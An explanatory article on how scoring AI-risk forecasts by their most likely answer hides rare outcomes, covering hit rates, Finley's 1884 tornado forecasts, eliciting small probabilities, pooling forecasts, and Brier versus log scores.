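# How scoring AI risk forecasts by their most likely answer hides rare but important outcomes

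## What is lost when a forecast is judged by its most likely answer

A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30%, the chance of a dry day is 70%, so the forecast's most likely answer, which statisticians call the mode, is "dry". People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also make probability forecasts, such as the chance that a newly released model causes a serious incident or that some dangerous ability appears before a certain year. Many of the outcomes that worry them most have a probability of a few per cent or less.

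The quickest way to judge forecasts is top-answer scoring, which checks whether the most likely answer came true and ignores the other probabilities. The usual summary is the hit rate, which *Scalable Variational Inference for Multinomial Probit Models under Large Choice Sets* (2025) defines as the proportion of cases where the most likely choice matches the observed one. Interpreting a hit rate also requires the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs across a class of similar cases. A 95% hit rate is impressive for coin tosses but worthless for predicting whether a given day is someone's birthday, because always answering "no" would be right more than 99% of the time.

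"Hit rate" has a second meaning in weather forecasting, where it often stands for the share of events that were forecast, such as the share of storms that had a warning. The reference site *Forecast verification* lists it as another name for the "probability of detection", and Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, use the phrase both ways within a few pages. Glahn (2004) thought that most people in atmospheric science knew "probability of detection" better. It is also the safer name for the share of events forecast, and it leaves "hit rate" free for the share of top answers that came true.

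Top-answer scoring is used in two quite different settings, one of which is the testing of forecasters. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), several recent tests of how well language models (the systems behind chatbots) forecast ask the model for a single outcome and mark it right or wrong. The paper objects that future events are random, whereas whether a photograph contains a cat is not, and it notes that forecasting platforms such as Metaculus almost always ask for probabilities.

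Safety tests of language models can also miss rare outcomes. A language model draws its words from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Testers often remove this variation with "greedy decoding", which takes the most probable word fragment at each step. (The resulting answer is not always the most probable one as a whole, but it is the closest approximation that takes little computation.) Greedy decoding was the dominant set-up in robustness tests when *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) appeared. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much it can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to several models. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random draws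 per request, Llama had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%.

### A thousand releases

Suppose developers release 1,000 models. 900 of them each have a 0.1% chance of a serious incident, and the other 100 each have a 5% chance. On average, the first group will have 0.9 incidents and the second will have 5, for a total of 5.9, so the base rate is 0.59%.

Forecaster X knows only the base rate and gives every release a 0.59% chance of an incident. Forecaster Y can tell the two groups apart, and gives 0.1% for the 900 lower-risk releases and 5% for the 100 higher-risk ones. Y knows more, but neither forecaster ever puts an incident above 50%, so their most likely answer is "no incident" for all 1,000 releases. That answer is right in 900 × 0.999 + 100 × 0.95 = 994.1 cases on average, so both forecasters have an expected hit rate of 99.41%.

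The tie does not come from averaging, either. Whatever happens, X and Y are right about the same releases and wrong about the same releases, so their hit rates agree to the last digit in every possible run of events. Ten thousand more releases would not separate them. Two worse forecasters get the same score as well:

| Forecaster | Probability for each of the 900 | Probability for each of the 100 | Sum of the probabilities | Expected hit rate |
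|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, base rate only | 0.59% | 0.59% | 5.9 | 99.41% |
| Y, tells the groups apart | 0.1% | 5% | 5.9 | 99.41% |
| Has the groups backwards | 5% | 0.1% | 45.1 | 99.41% |
| Rules incidents out | 0% | 0% | 0 | 99.41% |

The forecaster in the third row is wrong about which releases are dangerous and expects nearly eight times as many incidents as occur, but neither error lowers the forecaster's score.

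Y's extra knowledge would matter to anyone who had to act on the forecasts. An inspector with time to examine 100 of the 1,000 releases could use Y's forecasts to pick the 100 riskiest, which account for 5 of the 5.9 expected incidents. With X's forecasts, the inspector could do no better than choose 100 at random, which would catch an average of 0.59 incidents.

Top answers also give a misleading total when they are added up. X's probabilities sum to 5.9 incidents and so do Y's, but their top answers sum to zero. If the releases are independent of one another, the chance that all 1,000 pass without a serious incident is only about 0.24%. Y's top answer is "no" for each release, but "yes", at 99.8%, for whether any of the thousand will cause a serious incident. Both answers are correct, but only the probabilities add up to an expected total, so a reader who takes a column of "no incident"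 entries as a picture of the year ahead will badly underestimate the number of incidents to expect.

### Outcomes that never come first

Even an outcome that isn't rare can disappear in this way if another outcome is always more likely. Suppose a forecaster predicts each month which type of incident will do the most damage, and the true chances are always 40% for fraud, 25% for a leak of private data, and 35% for all other types combined. Over 100 months, fraud will do the most damage about 40 times and data leaks about 25 times, but the most likely answer will be fraud every month.

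The forecaster in this example has made no mistake, since the probabilities are exactly right. If a leak does the most damage in a given month, the top answer is wrong, but that is an ordinary surprise, because the forecaster had put the chance of the top answer being wrong at 60%. The lasting problem is that leaks are consistently non-modal, meaning that they are not the most likely outcome in any of the cases scored. The top answer therefore leaves out leaks every time, and these errors never cancel out.

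The contrast is clearer if the chance of a leak varies. Suppose it is 60% in 30 of the months and 10% in the other 70. Leaks still occur in 25 months on average (18 and 7), but they are now the most likely answer in 30. These answers are still wrong for some individual months, in both directions, but the total is roughly right. A scorer therefore can't infer much from an average probability of 25% about whether an outcome will be missing from the most likely answers. That depends on whether it is ever the most likely outcome, and a serious incident with at most a 5% chance per release never is.

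### Finley's tornadoes

People have made this complaint since the study of forecast quality began. In July 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces the dispute that followed. From March to May, Finley had forecast whether conditions favoured tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually for eight hours at a time. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 2,708 (96.6%) were right, but tornadoes had occurred in only 51 cases.

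By mid-August, a correspondent who signed as "G." had written to the journal *Science* that "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95% (quoted in Ebert and Milne). G. K. Gilbert then calculated from Finley's own figures that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right in 2,752 cases, or 98.2%. Finley scored lower because he forecast tornadoes 100 times, and 72 of those forecasts were false alarms.

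Still, Finley's forecasts showed some skill. A hundred warnings issued at random would have matched about 1.8 tornadoes, and his matched 28. Replies to his article proposed scores that would reflect this skill. Gilbert excluded the correct "no tornado" forecasts and subtracted the hits expected by chance. This gave (28 − 1.8) / (100 + 51 − 28 − 1.8), or 0.216, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast, 28 of 51, and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he had raised a false alarm, 72 of 2,752, for a score of 0.523. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero under either formula.

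The mathematician M. H. Doolittle did not think a better formula would solve the problem. He argued in 1888 that Finley's error was to average success over two different kinds of prediction. In a passage Murphy quotes, he wrote that Finley had supplied "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". He added that subtracting the effect of chance from the combined percentage only made its worthlessness harder to see.

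The two meanings of "hit rate" rank Finley and the ignoramus, who always forecasts "no tornado", in opposite order. Finley was correct in 96.6% of his forecasts, compared with 98.2% for the ignoramus. But his probability of detection, the share of tornadoes that were forecast, was 55%, while the ignoramus detected none.

Finley gave yes-or-no forecasts, but his record lets us turn them into probabilities. A tornado followed 28% of the time when he said "tornado", and in 23 of 2,703 cases, or 0.85%, when he said "no tornado". Suppose he had announced those probabilities instead, with the benefit of hindsight. He would have told the public that some districts faced more than thirty times the risk of others. But because 28% is below one half, his top answer would have been "no tornado" in all 2,803 cases, and top-answer scoring would have placed him level with the ignoramus. His hit rate would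 have risen, but it would not have reflected anything he knew about where tornadoes were more likely. He would have been in the same position as forecaster Y, but with real storms.

### Train's objection

Economists have met the same problem with discrete choice models, which estimate the probability that a person picks each of several options, such as car, bus or walking. Researchers have often summarized a model's success as the "percent correctly predicted", which is another name for the hit rate. Kenneth Train objected to this measure in his 2009 textbook. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, restate the argument that it treats a person with a 99% chance of choosing one option and a 1% chance of choosing the other the same as a person whose chances are 51% and 49%. Scoring the model this way means assuming that people always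 take their most probable option, even though the model gives the other options some probability too.

If 100 commuters each have a 51% chance of driving and a 49% chance of taking the bus, the probabilities imply 51 drivers and 49 bus passengers, but the most likely answers imply 100 drivers and an empty bus. This is the error that matters to a planner deciding how many buses to run, and Muñoz and colleagues point out that a less popular option may get no predictions. *Towards Locally Deployable Fine-Tuned Causal Large Language Models for Mode Choice Behaviour* (2025) similarly observes that a language model predicting how people travel can score very well on its most likely answers by getting the common means of transport right, while still selecting the uncommon ones too rarely.

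The hit rate discards even more information when there are three or more options. If the top answer of three has 50%, the hit rate is the same whether the other two have 49% and 1% or 25% each. It also stays the same when a better model raises the probability of the correct option from 51% to 90%, because that option was already on top. Because the hit rate can miss such large improvements, it is a crude way to choose between models, and choice modellers tend to report other measures beside it. *A Multinomial Probit Model for Asymmetric Choice Responses* (2026), for instance, also reports the log score, a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

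### When the top answer is the right thing to score

Top-answer scoring is still used after 140 years of this criticism, for decent reasons. Anyone can understand "right 83 times out of 100" and check it by hand. It also works for forecasts that don't include probabilities. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (2021) used plain accuracy because many of the classifiers it compared produce an answer without a probability, and a score based on probabilities would have excluded them.

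Some tasks require a single answer, such as deciding whether a passport gate should open. If all errors are also equally harmful, the most probable answer is the best one, because an answer is correct exactly as often as the outcome it names occurs. The hit rate then measures what the user cares about. Forecasts of serious AI incidents rarely meet either condition, because the forecaster doesn't have to name one outcome, and missing a disaster and taking a needless precaution are seldom equally harmful.

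Scoring only the most likely answer is sound as a check on one specific way in which another score could mislead. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) studies whether telling a language model which social group to imitate brings its judgements closer to that group's. Because a model might score well merely by spreading its probability over many options, the study also recomputed every result using "mode accuracy", a relative of the hit rate that credits the model only if its most probable option is also the most common human answer. A wide spread earns nothing under this measure, yet the benefit of naming the group rose from 0.014 to 0.032 for models without instruction training.

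In *Posterior Twins*, Das (2026) argues that many business questions are about direction, such as which message or offer will move most people the intended way. Das works for Twinning Labs, a company that simulates customers for businesses, and so has a product to sell. The paper's "modal accuracy" measures how close the model's most common answer is to the most common human answer on an ordered scale, so a near miss earns most of the credit. On 226 test items, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest modal accuracy (0.770) and the company's own TL-Twin Alpha had the lowest (0.705). But TL-Twin Alpha came closest to the full spread of human answers, as measured by Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted answers would have to be shifted along the scale to match the real ones. Its distance was 1.16, against 2.87 for Claude. Das sensibly proposes using the mode to pick a winner and the full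 distribution for pricing, forecasting and risk.

In both of these studies, the correct answer is itself a mode, the most common answer in a crowd. A forecast of an incident has no such crowd, because the incident either happens or doesn't. The top answer shows at most which of the two was more likely.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers partial evidence on how often the choice of measure changes which forecaster ranks higher. It tested 20 language models on predicting human behaviour, and ranked them once for predictions about individuals and once for predictions of the distribution across a population. Claude Opus 4.6 came 3rd on individuals and 9th on distributions, while Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, came 18th and 2nd. But the two rankings don't cleanly compare top-answer scoring with scoring of full probabilities, because only four of the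 11 tasks behind the individual ranking count correct answers. Of the others, five measure the average size of a numerical error, one counts wins in a game, and one rates written text.

The three tasks about survey answers are a fairer test, because the model gives one answer per person and is either right or wrong. That answer is a random draw rather than the model's most likely answer, but the difference may be small. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested 100 pairings of a survey question with an imaginary respondent, asking a model each one 50 times. For 57 of the pairings, the model gave the same answer every time.

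When Huang and colleagues gave models only a person's demographic details, GPT 5.6 Sol predicted the most survey answers correctly (32.4%) but ranked 13th of 20 on its predicted distribution. Centaur-70B ranked first on the distribution and tied for 15th on correct answers, with 24.7%. When the models could also see the person's answers to the survey's 49 other questions, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on both measures. This is roughly what one would expect, because the extra information means a model can put more probability on one answer, leaving less on the answers that top-answer scoring ignores.

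## Asking for and recording probabilities of rare outcomes

A scorer can work out the most likely answer from a set of probabilities but can't recover the probabilities from that answer. If forecaster Y had submitted only "no incident" a thousand times, a scorer couldn't tell which 100 of those answers stood for a 5% risk and which 900 for a 0.1% risk. Writing "unlikely" instead, or using a form that rounded 0.1% down to 0%, would also lose information. So the first step is to decide which outcomes to name, how to ask about them and what to record.

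### Naming the outcomes

A question that offers only "incident" and "no incident" puts a chatbot that insults a customer in the same class as a power cut that kills people. Severity steps separate them. Suppose a forecaster has to say how bad the worst harm from a new model will be in the twelve months after its release:

| Worst harm within 12 months | Probability |
|---|---|
| None on record | 80% |
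| Under $1 million in damage and no deaths | 15% |
| $1 million to under $1 billion, or 1 to 99 deaths | 4% |
| $1 billion or more, or at least 100 deaths | 0.4% |
| Anything else | 0.6% |

A yes-or-no question about any harm would have recorded the 20% and lost the 0.4%. The classes must not overlap, so the question needs a rule for an accident that costs $2 billion and kills one person, for example that it counts in the higher class. "Anything else" is for harms that neither money nor deaths can measure, such as theft of the model. If one of these happens, the scorer should score the 0.6% and record what happened, so that the next question can include it as a named class. Moving it into a named class afterwards would change the forecast.

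Splitting an outcome into parts can distort the answers, because people tend to judge an outcome less likely once they have seen the probability of each separate path to it. Psychologists call this the Unlikelihood Effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and traced much of the effect to a few people who gave extremely low answers. A simple precaution is to ask for the total separately. A forecaster who puts "any harm" at 12% but whose parts add up to 20% has to change one or the other. Checking each person's sums will catch this mismatch, which a group average might hide.

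Every question also needs a time limit. A steady risk of 1% a month comes to 11.4% over a year, so "1%" means little without a period, and a question with no end date can never resolve as "no". For events that may be far off, the forecaster can give the probability that the event happens by each of several dates and assign the rest to "later or never". Metaculus made this possible when it let forecasters put probability beyond the end of a question's range. Its *Numerical question updates* gives the example of a question about supersonic transport in which all dates after 2030 score the same and can count as "never".

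Someone must then decide what happened. Metaculus' *FAQ* asks for questions specific enough that everyone understands, before and after the event, which outcomes count. For an AI incident, that means settling in advance who judges, which records they consult, how much the AI system must have contributed to the harm, and how long to wait for late reports. When outcomes are rare, even a low error rate in judging can distort the record. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, about 994 pass without a serious incident. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of those as incidents, that adds about ten false incidents to the 5.9 real ones, so most of the recorded incidents are false.

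### Percentages, odds and quantiles

The simplest format, a single answer, can't record how likely a forecaster thinks a rare outcome is. A percentage works if the form accepts decimals. For probabilities below 1%, many people find a format like "1 in 10,000" easier to handle than "0.01%". People often call this format "odds", but strictly, the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, here 1 to 9,999.

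These formats are mathematically equivalent, but people don't treat them that way. A survey linked to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides evidence of this. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, brought together experts on global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The median expert on AI put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

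The institute put the same question to 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw about ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The medians were 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause, 600,000 and 750,000 times lower than the medians given in percentages.

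The follow-up changed the format and the list of examples at the same time. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers, described a further test that removed the lowest examples from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely", so it would be a mistake to read 1 in 30 million as the public's considered estimate, and the original 2% is just as doubtful.

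An older set of experiments helps separate the effects of the two changes. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) compared formats such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000" and found that the choice strongly affected the size of people's estimates. Showing people the risks of other events did not reduce the effect of format, but it did reduce gross overestimates of rare events.

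When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect would still matter, since a hundredfold drop would take the experts' 3% to 0.03%.

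Examples can also push estimates up. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't yet know whether examples help on average.

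Forecasters whose answers will be compared should all use the same format and see the same examples, and the record should include the format and the examples. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers, recommends giving a figure in more than one format and warns against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. A form can follow this advice by repeating each answer in a second format, such as "You entered 0.02%, which is 2 in 10,000. Is that what you meant?"

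Another option is to record powers of ten. *The Improbability Scale* proposes recording the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability, so that 1 in 1,000 becomes 3 and 1 in a million becomes 6. On this scale, the survey's two medians for AI extinction are 1.7 and 7.5. The scale makes it hard to confuse 0.001% with 0.00001%, but it is easy to read backwards because higher numbers mean less likely events.

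A question about a date or amount can give a probability and ask for the matching value, called a quantile. For example, forecasters might name the amount of damage that has a 5% chance of being exceeded, so they don't have to estimate a tiny probability. But quantiles don't describe the tail beyond the most extreme one requested. If the 5% point is $50 million, the worst 5% of cases could stop at $60 million or reach $60 billion. Question writers can address this by also asking for a more extreme quantile or for the probability that damage exceeds $1 billion.

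### Murphy's relative odds

Weather forecasters have long had to warn of events that rarely reach a high probability. Murphy (1991), in *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events*, argued against the usual practice of forecasting severe weather as "yes" or "no". A forecaster who is limited to those two answers and fears missing a disaster has a reason to say "yes" too often. Stating a probability removes that reason, because the forecaster can report what they believe and let each user decide how to act.

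A reader may dismiss a 5% forecast as low. Murphy suggested also reporting how the forecast compares with the base rate, for instance as relative odds, which are the forecast odds divided by the base-rate odds. For Y's riskier releases, the forecast odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526, and the base-rate odds are 0.0059/0.9941, or 0.0059, so the relative odds are about 8.9. They are about 0.17 for Y's safer releases and always exactly 1 for X's forecasts. The relative odds make it easy to see that Y, unlike X, is singling out some releases.

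Murphy meant relative odds to supplement the probability, and they should still be reported alongside it. Relative odds of 8.9 are alarming if the base rate is 5% but may not be if it is one in a million. Calculating them also requires a base rate, which one forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* described as often the hardest step. New kinds of AI incident may have no usable history. If forecasters start from different base rates, their relative odds aren't comparable, so the record needs both the base rate and the ratio.

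### The lowest probability a platform accepts

Metaculus accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. A forecaster who believes the chance of some disaster is one in a million has to enter a figure at least a thousand times higher, and anyone reading the record can't tell that forecaster from one who believes the chance is 0.1%. This may do little harm on a single question, but forecasts of 0.1% on a thousand such questions add up to one expected disaster, when the forecaster expected a thousandth of one.

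The floor exists because Metaculus' scores use the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 0% for something that then happens would score minus infinity. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the limits make −897 points the lowest possible Baseline score, on a scale where a 50% forecast scores zero. Forecasts of dates and amounts have a floor too, because the platform adds about 1% probability to every forecast, spread evenly over the question's range. Even the least likely tenth of the range therefore gets about 0.1%.

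On extinction questions, forecasters may also be tempted to enter the floor to win points. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment from a Metaculus user, who advised everyone to enter the lowest possible probability because they would collect the most points if humanity survived, and nobody would care about the score if it didn't. Forecasts at the floor may therefore include sincere estimates of 0.1%, much lower estimates that the form raised, and a few attempts to win points. Storing each probability as the forecaster first gave it, and applying a floor only when calculating a score, can avoid part of this confusion.

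### Asking a language model

Asking a language model a yes-or-no question 200 times and counting how often it answers "yes" does not give a reliable probability, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows. The paper gave GPT-4o a target distribution, such as A with probability 70% and B with 30%, and asked for one random draw in each of 200 separate calls. The model answered A all 200 times. When the paper swapped the two probabilities, the model answered B all 200 times.

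Across six such targets, the most common answer had an average share of 0.987, while the instructions called for 0.50. Raising the "temperature", the setting that makes a model's word choice more random, can't fix this, because the 70/30 target would need a temperature of about 17 and the maximum is 2. Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time on most targets, while the share of GPT-5.4's most common answer ranged from 0.46 to 0.945 across targets.

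The same models did far better when asked to describe the distribution in one call. The study measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. GPT-4o's average error was 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities, and between 0.43 and 0.52 across eight ways of asking it for single draws. This comparison favors describing the distribution, because the prompt had already stated the probabilities and the model could repeat them.

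A test on 100 survey questions was harder because the model had to estimate for itself how Americans' answers were distributed. Its error was 0.22 when it described the distribution directly and 0.46 when it answered as 100 imaginary respondents, one at a time. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the 0.46 error to 0.36.

A model that would write "5%" if asked for the probability of a rare outcome may well answer "no" 200 times out of 200 when asked whether it will happen, and counting those answers would put the risk at zero. It is better to ask for the probabilities of all the named outcomes in one reply and record those. An error of 0.22 on survey questions is still a reason not to trust the small numbers, since a stated distribution can be roughly right overall and still be wrong by a factor of ten about an answer with a 1% share.

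Repeated sampling is still the right way to measure what a model does. If a model gives a harmful reply in 3 of 10,000 draws, that is its measured rate under those conditions, even if it gives a different rate when asked. But it is a mistake to treat how often a model answers "yes" as its estimate of how often something happens in the world.

### Pooling without losing the minority

Combining several forecasters' answers into one number can erase a minority view as thoroughly as top-answer scoring does. Suppose five people put the chance of a catastrophic incident at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 5% and 20%. The median (the middle value) is 0.1%, while the mean is 5.06%.

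The third common method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability to odds (0.001001 three times, then 0.0526 and 0.25), multiplies the five together and takes the fifth root. That gives odds of 0.00667, or a probability of 0.66%. The three methods differ by a factor of 50, and they react very differently if one person changes their answer:

| Method | Original five | If the 20% becomes 99% | If one 0.1% becomes 1 in 10 million |
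|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean | 5.06% | 20.86% | 5.04% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.66% | 2.2% | 0.11% |

The median is useful because no single person can move it far, whether through a typing error, a joke or a wish to alarm people. But the median of these five forecasts would be the same if all five people had said 0.1%, so the higher forecasts from the two worried members have no effect on it. Metaculus's headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

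The mean suits a reader who thinks that one of the five forecasts is right but has no idea which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability is exactly the mean. The mean also matches the average expected loss. If the incident would cost $1 billion, the five forecasts imply expected losses that average $50.6 million, while the median implies $1 million. However, the mean depends heavily on the most worried person, whose forecast supplies 20 of the 25.3 percentage points that the five add up to.

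The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the group pools its forecasts before or after learning new evidence. Suppose all five learn of a test result that is three times as likely if the incident is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should triple their odds, which also triples the pooled odds. The mean of their probabilities depends on the order, giving 13.8% if the group pools first and 11.5% if it pools afterwards.

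This method's weakness is that it is sensitive to tiny numbers. A single forecast of zero makes the pooled forecast zero, however worried everyone else is. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which compares pooled forecasts from the tournament, leaves out the zeros, but this discards the least worried forecasters and so raises the result. A platform's floor can also raise the result. If the three low forecasters really believed one in a million and the form raised them to 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds should have been about 0.01%, not 0.66%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed.

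When forecasters hold rival theories about a risk and nobody knows which is right, the mean is the most defensible summary, provided someone has checked that the high forecasts are serious. The group should choose how to combine the forecasts before the outcome is known, and keep the five original numbers. Karger also pointed out that 3% and 0.3% are less than three percentage points apart but differ tenfold in expected damage. Rounding both to "a few per cent or less" hides that difference.

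### A most likely year and a median year

Forecasts of when something will happen lose information in a similar way. The most likely year can be years away from the median, which is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. They differ because an event can't happen in the past but can be delayed almost indefinitely.

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gave some AI capability a 6% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 48% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. The forecaster can say both "2027 is the most likely year" and "it probably won't happen by the end of 2027" without contradiction, since the chance of arrival by then is only 21%. The most likely answer also depends on how the question divides time. If the options were "before 2030" and "2030 or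 later", the most likely answer would be "2030 or later", at 56%.

A real forecast with this shape comes from Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), which asks when the last human would die in that case. At one point, 66 forecasters had a combined median of 2046, with a quarter of the probability before late 2032 and a quarter after early 2101. The probability averages about 1.9% per year between late 2032 and the median, and about 0.5% per year between the median and early 2101. The median alone does not show how much of the probability falls in the earlier years.

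*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, shows how easily readers can confuse a forecast's most likely answer with the whole forecast. It tells a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. The authors have explained that 2027 was their most likely year at the time of publication and that their median dates were somewhat later. Readers who call the forecast wrong if 2027 ends without such systems, or right if they arrive on time, would be scoring only its most likely answer.

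The whole story is also much less likely to be right than its date alone. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. That scenario may still be more likely than any other told in equal detail. Scoring the forecasters' views on timing fairly would require the probability they gave to each year, including the years in which their story doesn't take place.

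## How the Brier and log scores treat small probabilities

Two scores are in wide use for probability forecasts. Write f for the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a single question:

- the Brier score is (f − o)²
- the log score is −log₂ f if the event happened, and −log₂(1 − f) if it didn't

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. A forecaster who gave 5% to an incident that then occurred has a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 on that question and a log score of 4.32 bits. If the incident did not occur, the scores are 0.0025 and 0.074 bits. The log score is one bit when the forecaster gave 50% to what happened, and it rises by one bit each time that probability is halved.

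With three or more outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for all of them, while the log score still uses only the probability given to the outcome that happened. Some authors also use the summed version for yes-or-no questions, which doubles the Brier score. Others calculate the log score with natural logarithms, so that each unit equals 1.44 bits, or reverse the sign so that higher is better. Readers should therefore check which version each source uses before comparing scores.

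### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose the event's true probability is q. It happens with probability q, at a Brier cost of (1 − f)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, at a cost of f². The expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when f = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. Its excess score, the expected penalty beyond that of forecasting the true probability, is (f − q)².

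The expected log score is −q log₂ f − (1 − q) log₂(1 − f). Its slope has the same sign as f − q, so the penalty falls as f rises towards q and grows again beyond it. The log score is strictly proper too. Subtracting what the true probability would have received leaves an excess score of

q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)),

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The hit rate has no single best forecast. If q is 1%, every forecast below 50% gives "no" as the top answer and has an expected hit rate of 99%. The hit rate is proper because an honest forecast of 1% does as well as possible, but it isn't strictly proper because 0% and 49% do equally well. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure on yes-or-no questions.

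Leaving out the square in the Brier formula makes the score treat small probabilities worse. If an event has probability q and the forecast is f, the expected absolute error is q + f(1 − 2q), which is lowest at f = 0 whenever q is below one half. A contest scored this way would reward forecasters for giving every small risk a probability of zero.

The algebra also works if q stands for what the forecaster believes, so it still applies for readers who doubt that a one-off event has a true probability. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) points out that propriety is a property of the formula and doesn't require a true distribution to exist.

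### Mistakes about a 1% risk

The two scores agree that 1% is the best forecast of a 1% risk, but they disagree sharply about which wrong forecasts are worst:

| Forecast, when the true probability is 1% | Excess Brier score | Excess log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.119 |
| 0.01% | 0.000098 | 0.052 |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
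| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.036 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.103 |

Consider an event whose true probability is 1%. The expected Brier penalty for misstating that probability is about 20 times as large for a forecast of 5% as for a forecast of 0.1%, while the expected log penalty is less than twice as large. The Brier penalty depends on how many percentage points the forecast is from the true probability, and a forecast can't be more than one point below 1%. A forecast of 0% therefore gets the same expected Brier score as a forecast of 2%.

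The log score depends much more on ratios than the Brier score does, so it separates 0.1% from 0.01%, and 0.01% from one in a million, even though these forecasts get nearly identical Brier scores. But the log score doesn't always penalize underestimates more than overestimates. If the true probability is 1%, forecasts of 10% and 0.1% are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the expected penalty for 10% is about five times as large. Only a much lower forecast, something like one in a million, has a larger expected penalty than 10%.

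If an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) considers the zero a failure and 1 in 400 a reasonable attempt at a very small probability. Jewson argues from such cases that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score, and recommends a score based on the likelihood, which ranks forecasts in the same order as the log score.

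In a similar example from Jewson, the true chance is 1 in 10 and the two forecasts are zero and 1 in 4. Jewson writes that the likelihood favours 1 in 4 in every sample, but this is true only of samples in which the event occurs. Samples without the event matter more when the event is rarer, because there are more of them. An event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 independent trials, and if it never occurs, a forecaster who said zero gets the best possible Brier and log scores. The log score's infinite penalty deters forecasters who think ahead from saying zero, but it affects a reckless forecaster's score only if the event occurs.

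### Scoring the thousand releases

Forecaster X gave all 1,000 model releases the base rate, while forecaster Y could tell which 100 were riskier. They tied on hit rate, but both the Brier and log scores can separate them. Lower is better on both. Y's expected Brier score is about 4% better than X's (0.00565 versus 0.00587), and Y's expected log score is about 25% better (0.0389 versus 0.0522 bits).

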